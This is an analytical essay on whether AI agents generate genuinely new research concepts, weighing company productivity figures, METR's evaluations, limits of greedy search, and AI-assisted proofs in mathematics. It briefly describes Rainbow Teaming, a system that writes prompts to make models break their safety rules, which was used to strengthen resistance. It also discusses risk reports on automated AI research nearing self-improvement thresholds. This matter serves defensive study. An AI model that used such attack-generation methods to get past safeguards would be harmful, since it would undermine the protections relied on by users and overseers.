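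The fall in novelty ratings is surprising, because carrying out an idea doesn't change what earlier researchers have published. Raters can probably see more clearly what an idea involves when they read a finished paper, since a proposal can make a familiar method sound new. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the experiment had only 43 projects, and current models may do better than the 2024 model it used. Still, the experiment is good evidence that novelty ratings of untested proposals can overstate how new AI's ideas are, even when the raters are experts and don't know who wrote each proposal.

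## What AI companies report about their own research

The studies described so far mostly used models that anyone can pay to use, on modest budgets. Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger unreleased models, far more computing power, and research programmes that use both. If agents are producing new concepts anywhere, these companies are a likely place. Outsiders can't inspect the research, so they depend on the figures the companies choose to publish, most of which measure how much work the agents do.

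### Code, output and working hours

Anthropic published internal figures in June 2026, in the essay that also reported the 52-fold speedup of training code. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and a second report with the same title in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results of the November report and a newer figure from Anthropic.

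| Company and period | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | over 80% | Share of merged code that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | 8 times | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 4 times | Output with AI compared with none, as 130 research staff estimated it (median) |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | Share of research and development work that Claude led |
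| OpenAI, August 2026 | 3.1 | Eight-hour agent workdays per human workday |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 5.7 | Eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 46% | Delegated tasks of two to four human hours that agents finished unaided |

The 80% figure is conservative, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code and some of the remaining lines come from automatic generators rather than people. But it doesn't show who came up with the ideas behind the code. If a researcher invented a new architecture and had Claude write every line of it, Claude's share of the code would be 100%. A new idea may also take almost no code, as with the optimizer Lion, whose update rule fits in three lines.

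Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the rise implies for research. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code, and each result still needs as much code as before. By Amdahl's law, even if writing code took no time, the number of results, and with it the amount of code, could only double. For code to rise eightfold with the same amount per result, engineers would have had to spend at least 1 − 1/8 = 87.5% of their time writing it. More likely, they now write more code for each result.

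If a line of code is still worth as much as before 2025, as Kwa assumes, then a researcher's total output has more than doubled according to all the economic models in Kwa's note. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption is doubtful because some of the new code is work that engineers used to skip. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. A comment on Kwa's note raises the possibility that agents let a team test more product ideas at lower cost, but that the team finds good ones about as often as before. If research works the same way, the amount of code could rise eightfold without any increase in good ideas.

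The people who use the tools guessed that their output had increased fourfold, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools, the median participant reported working three times as fast but increasing the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

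OpenAI's agent workdays measure only how long agents run. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) distinguishes this from counting discoveries or improvements to models. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday. Use is growing fast. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October.

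OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, although its computing power had also grown. More experiments don't necessarily lead to more ideas. For example, Prime Intellect's agents made about 10,000 training runs in the NanoGPT speedrun but set their records mostly with other people's methods.

### Success on delegated tasks

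In 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it says it has met that goal. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can meet that definition without producing any new ideas, because a person defines the task. In the six months before the September report, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed.

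The November report counts tasks that agents finished without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that researchers also changed what they delegated, which could matter because results vary widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in TechRadar that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing inference code, the code that runs a finished model for its users.

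For example, if researchers delegated only these two kinds of task and monitoring rose from 40% to 60% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from about 47% to 57% even if the agents did not improve.

A more basic limitation is that OpenAI sorts tasks by how long a person would need to do them. This works for tasks people already know how to do, but nobody could have estimated in advance how many hours it would take to invent the transformer. The measure therefore leaves out the work most likely to produce new concepts.

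Anthropic's figures on task success have the same limitation. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. In one such task, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another and traced the crashes to a single debugging flag in about two hours, when this would normally take two to three days. The result was a faster repair, not a new concept.

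The share of research and development that Claude "led" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. According to The Rundown AI, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A broad prompt leaves the agent more room to have an idea than a narrow one does, but Anthropic's example is another repair, of a broken pipeline.

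OpenAI's September report addresses more directly whether agents produce new concepts. It sorts the text that agents produce into six phases of AI research defined by the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. New concepts would mostly come from the first two. High-level planning still made up only a minimal share of the agents' output in August. That share probably understates the agents' part in planning, since a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out. But OpenAI states that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

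### Anthropic's next-step comparison

Anthropic tested Claude's research judgment on real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. Anthropic looked for moments when the researcher had taken a detour that sent the session off course, and found 129. It showed various models only the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

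Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is unfair to the researcher, because it chose only moments when the researcher had gone wrong. If someone collects a chess player's 129 worst moves and shows the positions to a second player of equal strength, the second player will often find a better move. Anthropic didn't ask a second researcher to suggest next steps, so nobody knows how often another person would have done better than the first researcher under the same conditions.

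Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic did this to check whether the judge simply favours models, and the result is reassuring on that point. It also allows a rough estimate of how a model would do in ordinary research. If researchers go wrong in a share w of their decisions, the model has the better next step in

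0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

of all cases. This exceeds one half only if w is greater than 0.30/0.44, or 68%. Researchers would have to be on a detour in more than two thirds of their decisions before the model became the better guide. The true threshold could be different, because both sets leave out moments when the researcher's choice was merely reasonable.

The test is more useful for comparing models. With 129 moments, each percentage has a standard error of about four points, so the rise from 51% to 64% is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The rise is good evidence that Claude is getting better at steering an investigation. It doesn't show whether Claude is getting better at inventing things, because the better next step in a stalled investigation is usually something familiar, like checking the data or rerunning a test with one setting changed.

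### METR's tests of research judgment

METR's evaluation of public models in November 2026 separates tasks with checkable answers from tasks that call for judgment. For the checkable tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports each model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon doubled every four months in the original version of this test. The new version adds much longer tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

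The models did much worse on tasks that required judgment. One task was to design new evaluations of AI models. METR's researchers scored these evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that they considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing an evaluation is part of METR's own research, and no program can check whether the design is good, so the experiment tests something close to what a company would need from an agent with original ideas. METR's staff may be demanding judges, and a human outsider's proposals might have failed too. Still, it is striking that the models produced no useful designs when they can do many hours of skilled work in other areas. The result fits the shadow evaluations by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, in which agents handled the engineering well but chose poor tests for their hypotheses. Kapoor,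 quoted in Newsroom America, was not surprised by METR's results.

### What staff say about who has the ideas

In May 2026, Anthropic's employees mostly described a division of labour between people and models. One wrote that "humans have ideas" and that models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times as fast as before. Another saw the human advantage in "seeing the bigger picture" and thinking beyond the immediate task. These are individual opinions, and Anthropic chose which ones to print. But the essay argues that AI is speeding up AI research, so Anthropic had little reason to prefer remarks that credit people with the ideas.

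According to the same essay, work with Claude has led to far more new ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue. This doesn't necessarily contradict the employees, because the new ideas could all be variations on known methods, in which case the scarce skill would be choosing among them.

OpenAI interviewed its researchers for the November report. They criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited humans with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pre-training for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better than AI at coming up with ideas.

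The statement about GPT-6.2 Astra gives an agent more credit for the thinking behind a released model than anything else in either company's reports, but it is vague. An insight about pre-training could be that a different mix of data works better (grade 1), that a technique from another field applies (grade 3), or that the model should learn from a new kind of objective (grade 4 or 5). "Helped" could mean that Codex proposed the insight or that it ran the analysis in which a person noticed it. Still, the change from one model to the next within a few months is a reason not to assume that the employees' remarks from May will stay true.

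In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. This doesn't show that the agents produce new concepts, since a good research assistant can be that valuable without inventing anything.

### Agents' contributions to released models

The best-documented contribution of an agent to a released model is still a rule for choosing tile sizes from Google's AlphaEvolve, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is tuning rather than a new concept. OpenAI has stated that GPT-5.6 Sol helped to post-train a smaller model. This is a step towards AI systems that build other AI systems, but post-training includes much routine work, such as preparing data, launching runs and comparing checkpoints. PostTrainBench showed that agents can do much of this work with existing methods,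 so OpenAI's statement alone is not evidence of a new method.

Outsiders have looked for novelty in the models themselves. Some commentators have linked GPT-6 Astra to "looping", in which a model passes its intermediate results through the same layers several times, adding depth without adding weights. In an article from the technology company Sify, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka notes that looping has appeared in research for years. If Astra uses looping, it uses a known technique, and nothing public suggests that an agent proposed it. According to Latent Space, OpenAI's Mark Chen attributed the model to long work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and post-training. These are the usual stages of training, which is some evidence against an entirely new way of training, though a lot can change within each stage.

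### Judgments about acceleration

Companies also estimate how much AI has sped up their research as a whole. Some of these estimates appear in system cards, which companies publish with new models to describe tests and risks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model.

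*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which has two conditions. Capabilities must improve, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to growth in computing power or other inputs.

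In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report was less certain, giving a central estimate just below 2 and adding that a higher figure seemed plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic then wrote in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

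METR's own assessment took 11 weeks and included interviews with roughly 15 employees. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. On a simple reading, the rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the earlier one (1 + 0.2 × 0.9).

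If these estimates are right, agents matter a great deal to the pace of AI research. But neither the estimates nor the threshold depends on where the ideas come from. Most of the gain in the NanoGPT speedrun came from imported and adapted ideas, and a company could likewise double its pace by finding, testing and combining known techniques faster.

### Nothing to report, or a trade secret?

In their reports, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI credits an agent with a new architecture or training regime in a released model. This may be because no agent has produced one, or because the companies have not disclosed it.

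The companies have reasons to keep a new training regime secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and a new training regime would fit that description. OpenAI says it will balance openness about its progress against the need to protect proprietary information. Both companies would have the same reasons for secrecy whether an AI or a person had come up with the regime.

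METR was studying the pace of progress, and the data it received included measurements of pre-training and reinforcement learning, amounts of compute, benchmark scores and forecasts. A company would want to hide those figures from competitors even if all its methods were standard, so the redactions aren't a sign that Anthropic is hiding an invention. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

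The argument for treating the companies' silence as evidence is stronger. A company can credit an agent with a discovery without describing the discovery, as OpenAI nearly did when it reported Codex's help with the pre-training insights. Both companies also readily publicize their models' achievements. OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026, and had to withdraw three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and an agent that had invented a successor to the transformer would have been very attractive to investors.

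There is also direct evidence about architectures. Anthropic's June essay mentions in passing that all current frontier models use the transformer. Unless Anthropic was mistaken about its competitors, no frontier model released by then had a grade 5 architecture that came from an agent. The statement doesn't rule out a new mechanism inside a transformer, and it doesn't cover how companies train their models.

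A company's silence is therefore fairly good evidence that its agents haven't produced a new family of architectures, but much weaker evidence that they haven't produced a new training method. Outsiders can't discover a training method by using the finished model, and the company has strong reasons to keep it secret. A released model could already use an agent's grade 4 idea without anyone outside the company knowing, and the insights behind GPT-6.2 Astra are the most obvious place to look for one.

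## Why agents stay close to known methods

Agents have run well over ten thousand public experiments on training methods and architectures, and their best results are still small changes to something people had already built. Possible reasons are that agents discard good ideas too early in their search, that their experiments are too small to show how good a new idea is, and that agents keep proposing the same things. Engineers could work on all of these problems, but they could do much less if a language model can't get beyond its training data. The mathematical results of 2026 can be used to test that claim.

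### Keeping only what helps at once

Roberta Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind, said in a 2026 talk that agents stay close to known methods because of how they search. According to *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), Air Street Press' write-up of the talk, agents working on open problems improve early and then stall, while human experts on the same problems keep improving with more time. Raileanu compares the agents to a climber who only steps upwards, and so reaches the top of the nearest hill but can't cross a valley to a higher one.

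Suppose an agent is trying to lower a model's prediction error, and a new memory rule works well only with a new learning-rate schedule.

| Version | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.00 |
| New memory rule only | 3.05 |
| New schedule only | 3.02 |
| Both | 2.90 |

The agent tests the memory rule, sees a higher error and rejects it. Then it tests the schedule and rejects that too, so it never runs the best version. Meanwhile, ten routine tweaks that each lower the error by 0.005 would bring it down to 2.95, and the log would show steady progress.

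An agent can't practically test every combination of changes, since a hundred candidates make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. A human researcher with a theory of why two changes belong together will accept bad results for a while to get them working together.

In Raileanu's historical example, the gap between the known method and the better one is much wider. Nobody in the 1800s could have built a personal computer by improving the abacus. Computers required the vacuum tube, which came from work on amplifying radio signals. Raileanu takes this argument from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman's book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. An agent with a single fixed metric would have discarded the vacuum tube because it doesn't improve an abacus.

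Some direct evidence of such valleys in real training code comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, where Claude Fable 5 found pairs of changes that hurt individually but helped together. So an agent can cross a narrow valley if it thinks to try. The agents in the shadow evaluations didn't do this, and instead dropped their early ideas and never started over.

Some systems, such as AlphaEvolve and ASI-ARCH, already search less greedily by keeping many candidates, but they have produced mostly recombinations of known methods. The evolved scaffold that included a reminder to try something structural led an agent to rewrite Python code in C. Less greedy search seems to produce bigger changes, but there is little evidence so far that those changes are more novel.

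Raileanu would reward candidates for being novel, varied and interesting as well as for performing well. Her team did this in Rainbow Teaming, a system that writes prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules. It sorts the prompts into a grid by type of risk and style of attack, and uses prompts that worked in one cell as starting points for another. Training a model on these prompts made it measurably more resistant to such attacks.

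To do the same for research ideas, someone has to score how interesting each idea is, and Raileanu's stopgap is to have a language model do it. Language models have a poor record of judging novelty, so this doesn't solve the problem. Raileanu seems to agree, and asked the audience, "do you have the right signal?" A reader commented under the write-up that a promising dead end turns out to be useful only when it is combined with something later, so the agent has to decide whether to keep it before that evidence exists.

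### Small experiments

Even an agent willing to wait might never see a new idea succeed, because nearly all its experiments use small models and short runs. Suppose an established design has an error of 3.0 in a small test, and that error falls by 0.10 with every tenfold increase in compute. A new design's error starts at 3.1 but falls by 0.15. An agent that compares them only in the small test will reject the new design, even though it would match the established one at 100 times the compute and have a lower error, 2.5 against 2.6, at 10,000 times.

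An agent that rejected a new design after small runs would struggle to find out that it was wrong, because a budget for 700 small runs covers only seven at the scale where the two designs perform equally well. The comparison also favors the old design because people have spent years tuning its settings, while the new one is untuned.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes testing as the general bottleneck in science now that agents can generate ideas easily. In its opening example, the microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. Before they published the answer, Penadés gave the problem to Google's Co-Scientist agent. Within two days it returned five hypotheses, and the one it ranked first was the team's own.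 Without the team's years of work, nobody would have known that this hypothesis was right.

Google DeepMind contrasts biology with mathematics and computer science, where a computer can check the results. AI research only partly belongs in that second group. A verifier can test a kernel in seconds, but properly testing an architecture requires a training run at the scale where companies would use it. Architecture researchers therefore have to wait for training runs much as biologists wait for cell cultures.

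In some of the agents' own results, a small test favoured a change that didn't hold up. Karpathy's autoresearch halved the batch size, which helped in five-minute runs but in few other settings, and several of the ten-week vision agent's findings reversed in a larger model. It is harder to find good ideas that a small test wrongly rejected, because nobody later runs the rejected ideas at full scale.

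The main objection to this explanation is that people also rely on small experiments. Muon and the transformer both showed gains early, at scales tiny by today's standards. Small experiments probably make agents miss some discoveries, but they don't explain why people invented Muon in a contest where agents, with thousands of runs, invented nothing comparable.

### The same ideas again

Agents may also test too few different ideas. Audran-Reiss and colleagues (2025) studied about 11,000 agent runs on MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past machine-learning competitions. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reports their finding that the diversity of an agent's ideas predicted its performance. This could be because better models both write better code and have more varied ideas, so the researchers also varied diversity directly in a controlled experiment. More diverse agents again did better.

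This is good evidence that diversity helps agents perform, but weaker evidence about new concepts. An agent needs one working entry for a competition, and if it has several approaches, it can try another when it can't get the first one to run. Its ideas can be diverse without being new, as when it tries decision trees, a convolutional network and a transformer.

The likely mechanism is simple. A language model draws its proposals from a probability distribution, and every copy starts with the same weights. If an unusual idea has one chance in a thousand of coming up in each proposal, then after 700 proposals the chance of having seen it at all is

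1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50

If the idea also has only a one-in-five chance of surviving its first small test, the chance that the search finds and keeps it drops to about 13%. The explanations therefore compound one another, because an agent that rarely has an unusual idea is even less likely to keep one when the first test usually rejects it.

Asking an agent for bolder ideas can make its ideas less diverse. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of ideas for new products, measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between ideas. An agent that repeatedly revised its ideas to make them bolder scored 0.575, compared with 0.739 when people picked the problem and the agent supplied the solution. People working without AI produced the most diverse ideas. Product ideas are very different from optimizers, but the result is consistent with Tang and Yang's finding that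 agents' research ideas mostly keep the question and change the method.

Adding more agents helps less than one might expect. *AI for Auto-Research* describes VirSci, a simulated scientific community whose members discuss ideas. Its novelty score was 5.24, compared with 4.94 for the single-agent AI Scientist, and it did best with eight members, five rounds of discussion and a half-varied team. Discussion can also make agents agree too soon, a problem that *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies in groups of agents that write research proposals together. Similarly, in the search that produced CFDN, a team without different disciplinary profiles stopped improving early.

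Human researchers who rely on the same models may also become more alike. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which access to AI improved individual writers' stories but made the stories more similar.

More diversity would not be enough, because an agent would also need to tell which unusual ideas are good. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* found that the idea stages of automated scientists, run on their own, produced the most feasible proposals in its comparison. With GPT-5.4, the AI Scientist's proposals were also the least original. Google DeepMind's researchers describe the same tension, saying that an agent tuned for caution drifts towards known ideas, while one tuned for originality is more likely to go wrong. In ASI-ARCH, unusual components were less common among the winning designs.

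### Misra's argument

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thinks agents stay close to known methods because of the language model itself. In a podcast interview that *Columbia CS Professor* (2025) summarizes, he says that "right now these models navigate, they do not create." He describes the model as moving through a "known Bayesian manifold". A manifold is a smooth surface that can have very many dimensions. Roughly, the training data define the surface, the prompt places the model somewhere on it, and the model uses the prompt as evidence about what should come next.

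On this view, a model can combine ideas from distant areas of human knowledge, even ones that no person has combined, but it can't add a new area. For that, Misra says, "we need an architectural advance". Part of the reason is that models work in language, whereas a person catching a ball simulates its path without using words.

Misra's main example is relativity. Misra argues that a language model trained only on physics from before 1915 would never have arrived at the theory, because "Einstein had to reject the Newtonian physics" that the model would have learned from its training data.

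Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, makes a related argument in *LLMs can't jump*, also using Einstein as the example. Zahavy distinguishes induction (finding patterns in data), deduction (drawing out what follows from premises) and abduction (forming a new hypothesis to explain the facts). Models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, including formal proof, but Zahavy thinks they have no mechanism for abduction. General relativity is hard to explain if creativity is data compression, because Einstein had so little data to compress.

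Both arguments are hard to test because nobody can draw the surface in advance. After a model succeeds, a defender of either argument can say that the answer must have been on the surface already. The relativity example is more useful because it predicts that a model should fail when the solution requires it to go against what most experts have written.

### Unit distances

An AI result in mathematics contradicted that prediction in May 2026, and larger results followed. By the end of November, AI had produced proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The unit distance result is the best one for judging originality, because the mathematicians who checked it have described in detail where each idea came from.

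In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. Because 3² + 4² = 5², a point well inside a large grid has 12 others at distance 5, and shrinking the grid fivefold turns all those distances into 1. With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed this bound.

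In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians simplify the proof. Most of its parts were already known. The points of a grid behave like numbers of the form a + bi, and mathematicians know many larger number systems, called number fields, that behave similarly. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build infinite towers of these fields with the right properties. The step that produces many suitable numbers inside a field resembles an argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Number fields had also been used in combinatorial constructions before.

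The model's new step was to keep the primes fixed and let the fields grow without limit, whereas Erdős had used more and more primes in a fixed field. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that people would have missed this because the natural generalization is to try one larger field, which gives the same bound as Erdős's grid whichever field one picks. That result gives no reason to expect that a sequence of growing fields would do better.

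A hill-climbing search stops on a plateau like this one. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had looked for a counterexample. He had thought of using growing fields but found them "very scary" because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. The model kept going. It also spent most of its reasoning on constructing a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture and nobody had told it to doubt them.

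The nine disagree about how original the idea is. Arul Shankar concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Timothy Gowers is more reserved and suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is about

2^k + t

since someone without the hints could try all 2^k of them. Ten bits mean about a thousand attempts, and 30 bits about a billion. For unit distances, Gowers thinks a few fairly generic hints would nearly be enough: look for a counterexample, generalize the grid, and try a sequence of growing fields. Gowers's hunch is that Guth and Katz's celebrated proof about a related problem, on the number of distinct distances, would have needed many more.

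This step rates at least a 4 by the standard that earned CFDN a 4, though it is clearly a smaller conceptual advance than relativity. Thomas Bloom notes that it brings no powerful new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the right group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one, but nobody had a reason to assemble that group.

Before the model started work, people had posed the problem and built the theory it drew on, and OpenAI chose what to give it. Afterwards, mathematicians simplified the argument. Their explicit version gives an exponent only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1, and Sawin then raised the exponent to about 1.014, as Senger (2026) notes in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*.

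The successes are also a selected sample. Daniel Litt observes that the best autonomous results have come from running AI on whole lists of problems, of which it solved some. Wood adds that one success doesn't show how often models have claimed a proof and been wrong. A few successes therefore show that a model can have such an idea, but not how often it does.

### The Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis

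The Jacobian conjecture is that any map made of polynomials that is reversible near every point is also reversible as a whole. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable. The map sends three different points to the same point, so it is not reversible as a whole.

Terence Tao explains the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. It is very quick to check, but a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it, because more than a thousand unwanted terms have to cancel at once.

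People later found an elegant reason why it works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. There are usually three ways to split the cubic back into such factors, depending on which of its three roots goes to the linear factor, so the multiplication is not reversible as a whole. But changing the two factors very slightly barely moves the roots, and it is still clear which one belongs to the linear factor. The multiplication is therefore reversible close to any point where the two factors share no root. The last step restricts the problem to a three-dimensional slice that turns out to be equivalent to ordinary space. Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for that part.

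Factoring polynomials is a very old subject, so the mathematics involved was available to everyone. The counterexample to a famous conjecture was new, as was the discovery that such simple mathematics could produce one. It is harder to say whether Claude had the idea behind it, because Claude may have found it in a different way than the explanation suggests. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that it "would be nice to be able to tell a story" about why the example works.

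It is also unclear how to divide the credit between human and AI. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credits Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the map. In The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautions that the result took more than a one-line prompt.

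The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November, is the strongest case. It gives the best possible bound on the error in estimating the number of primes up to a given size. Mathematicians proved an analogous statement, with polynomials in place of whole numbers, decades ago, and Stepanov found an especially simple proof. He built a function that vanishes several times at each point to be counted. If a polynomial of degree 100 vanishes five times at each of these points, there can be at most 20 of them.

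That method had no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, because it detects repeated vanishing by differentiating, and there is no ordinary way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge describes a substitute, a long chain of theta lifts, in a note quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A theta lift is an established operation that turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in the chain imitates some of the repeated vanishing. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, which Alpöge expects to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". When X is one million, the chain has 1,000 lifts.

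By Alpöge's account, the direction came from Alpöge, who was already working towards combining two ideas from a simplified setting, one of them new, and who guided Claude to the right analogous situation. Claude then "far outpaced" Alpöge, making tens of surprising contributions. Alpöge works at Anthropic, was writing in the excitement of the moment, and doesn't say in the note who first had the ideas in the simplified setting. Still, a mathematician of that standing has little reason to give away credit for the most famous problem in the subject.

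In May, Gowers was relieved that the unit distance result was a counterexample, because a proof would have seemed to need a major new idea. Six months later, AI had helped prove something much harder. He had half expected this, having bet that progress would not level off.

Nobody can yet say exactly how deep the new ideas go. The original proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis has about 17 million lines of computer-checked code. Rubinstein (2026) confirmed the proof by several independent checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and is writing a guide for human readers. The guide is 265 pages long so far and still relies on 13 hypotheses that it takes from the computer proof or leaves for later. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

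### Theorems and architectures

These results contradict the strong form of Misra's argument. A model's result on unit distances went against expert opinion, and the chain of theta lifts looks much more like a new construction than a retracing of published work. If the known surface is widened to include everything that anyone could ever build from published mathematics, then it also includes most human mathematics, and it might include the next transformer. Zahavy's distinction between deduction and abduction is also less clear here. Checking a proof is deduction, but deciding that a thousand lifts might replace a derivative is a guess about what would work, which is close to what Zahavy means by abduction.

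Agents may still be limited in finding new questions, and work in mathematics hasn't yet tested this. In all three cases, people had stated the question long before. They had already chosen unit distances as a subject worth studying and invented the concept of a Jacobian.

Exact feedback from a checker does not seem to be enough to produce original ideas, since kernel agents get precise feedback and still came up with standard techniques. The mathematical results may have been more original partly because they came from stronger or unreleased models, while AVO ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

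Whether feedback rewards partial progress may matter as much as how precise it is. An agent optimizing a kernel gets a better score for every 1% improvement, so it can spend a week making small adjustments. An agent working on a conjecture gets no credit for an argument that almost works, so small steps don't help it. AlphaEvolve's mathematical records fit this pattern, since the score rose with every improvement and the system found better instances of known ideas. This is an inference from a few cases with different models, and nobody has tested it directly.

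Exact feedback during the search may not have been necessary. OpenAI's model produced the unit distance proof in one attempt, and people checked it afterwards. But the model was working in a subject where it could test each step by reasoning. A neural network designer can also reason about what a memory rule will store and forget, as the agents behind CFDN did, but no known argument can show whether a model with that rule will predict text better at a trillion weights. Somebody has to train the model to find out, so the cost of large experiments is again an obstacle.

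The standard for success also differs. A proof settles a question even if nobody understands it, but an architecture has to be useful to people who will change it, combine it with other parts and run it on new tasks. An idea as good as FlashAttention's would have much less influence if an agent found it in a form other engineers couldn't read. Tao thinks understanding matters in mathematics too. In *Math 2.0* (2026), he complains of an "excessive emphasis on automated solving of open problems by AI", and in another lecture, which McBurnett quotes, he praises the work of giving a theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof".

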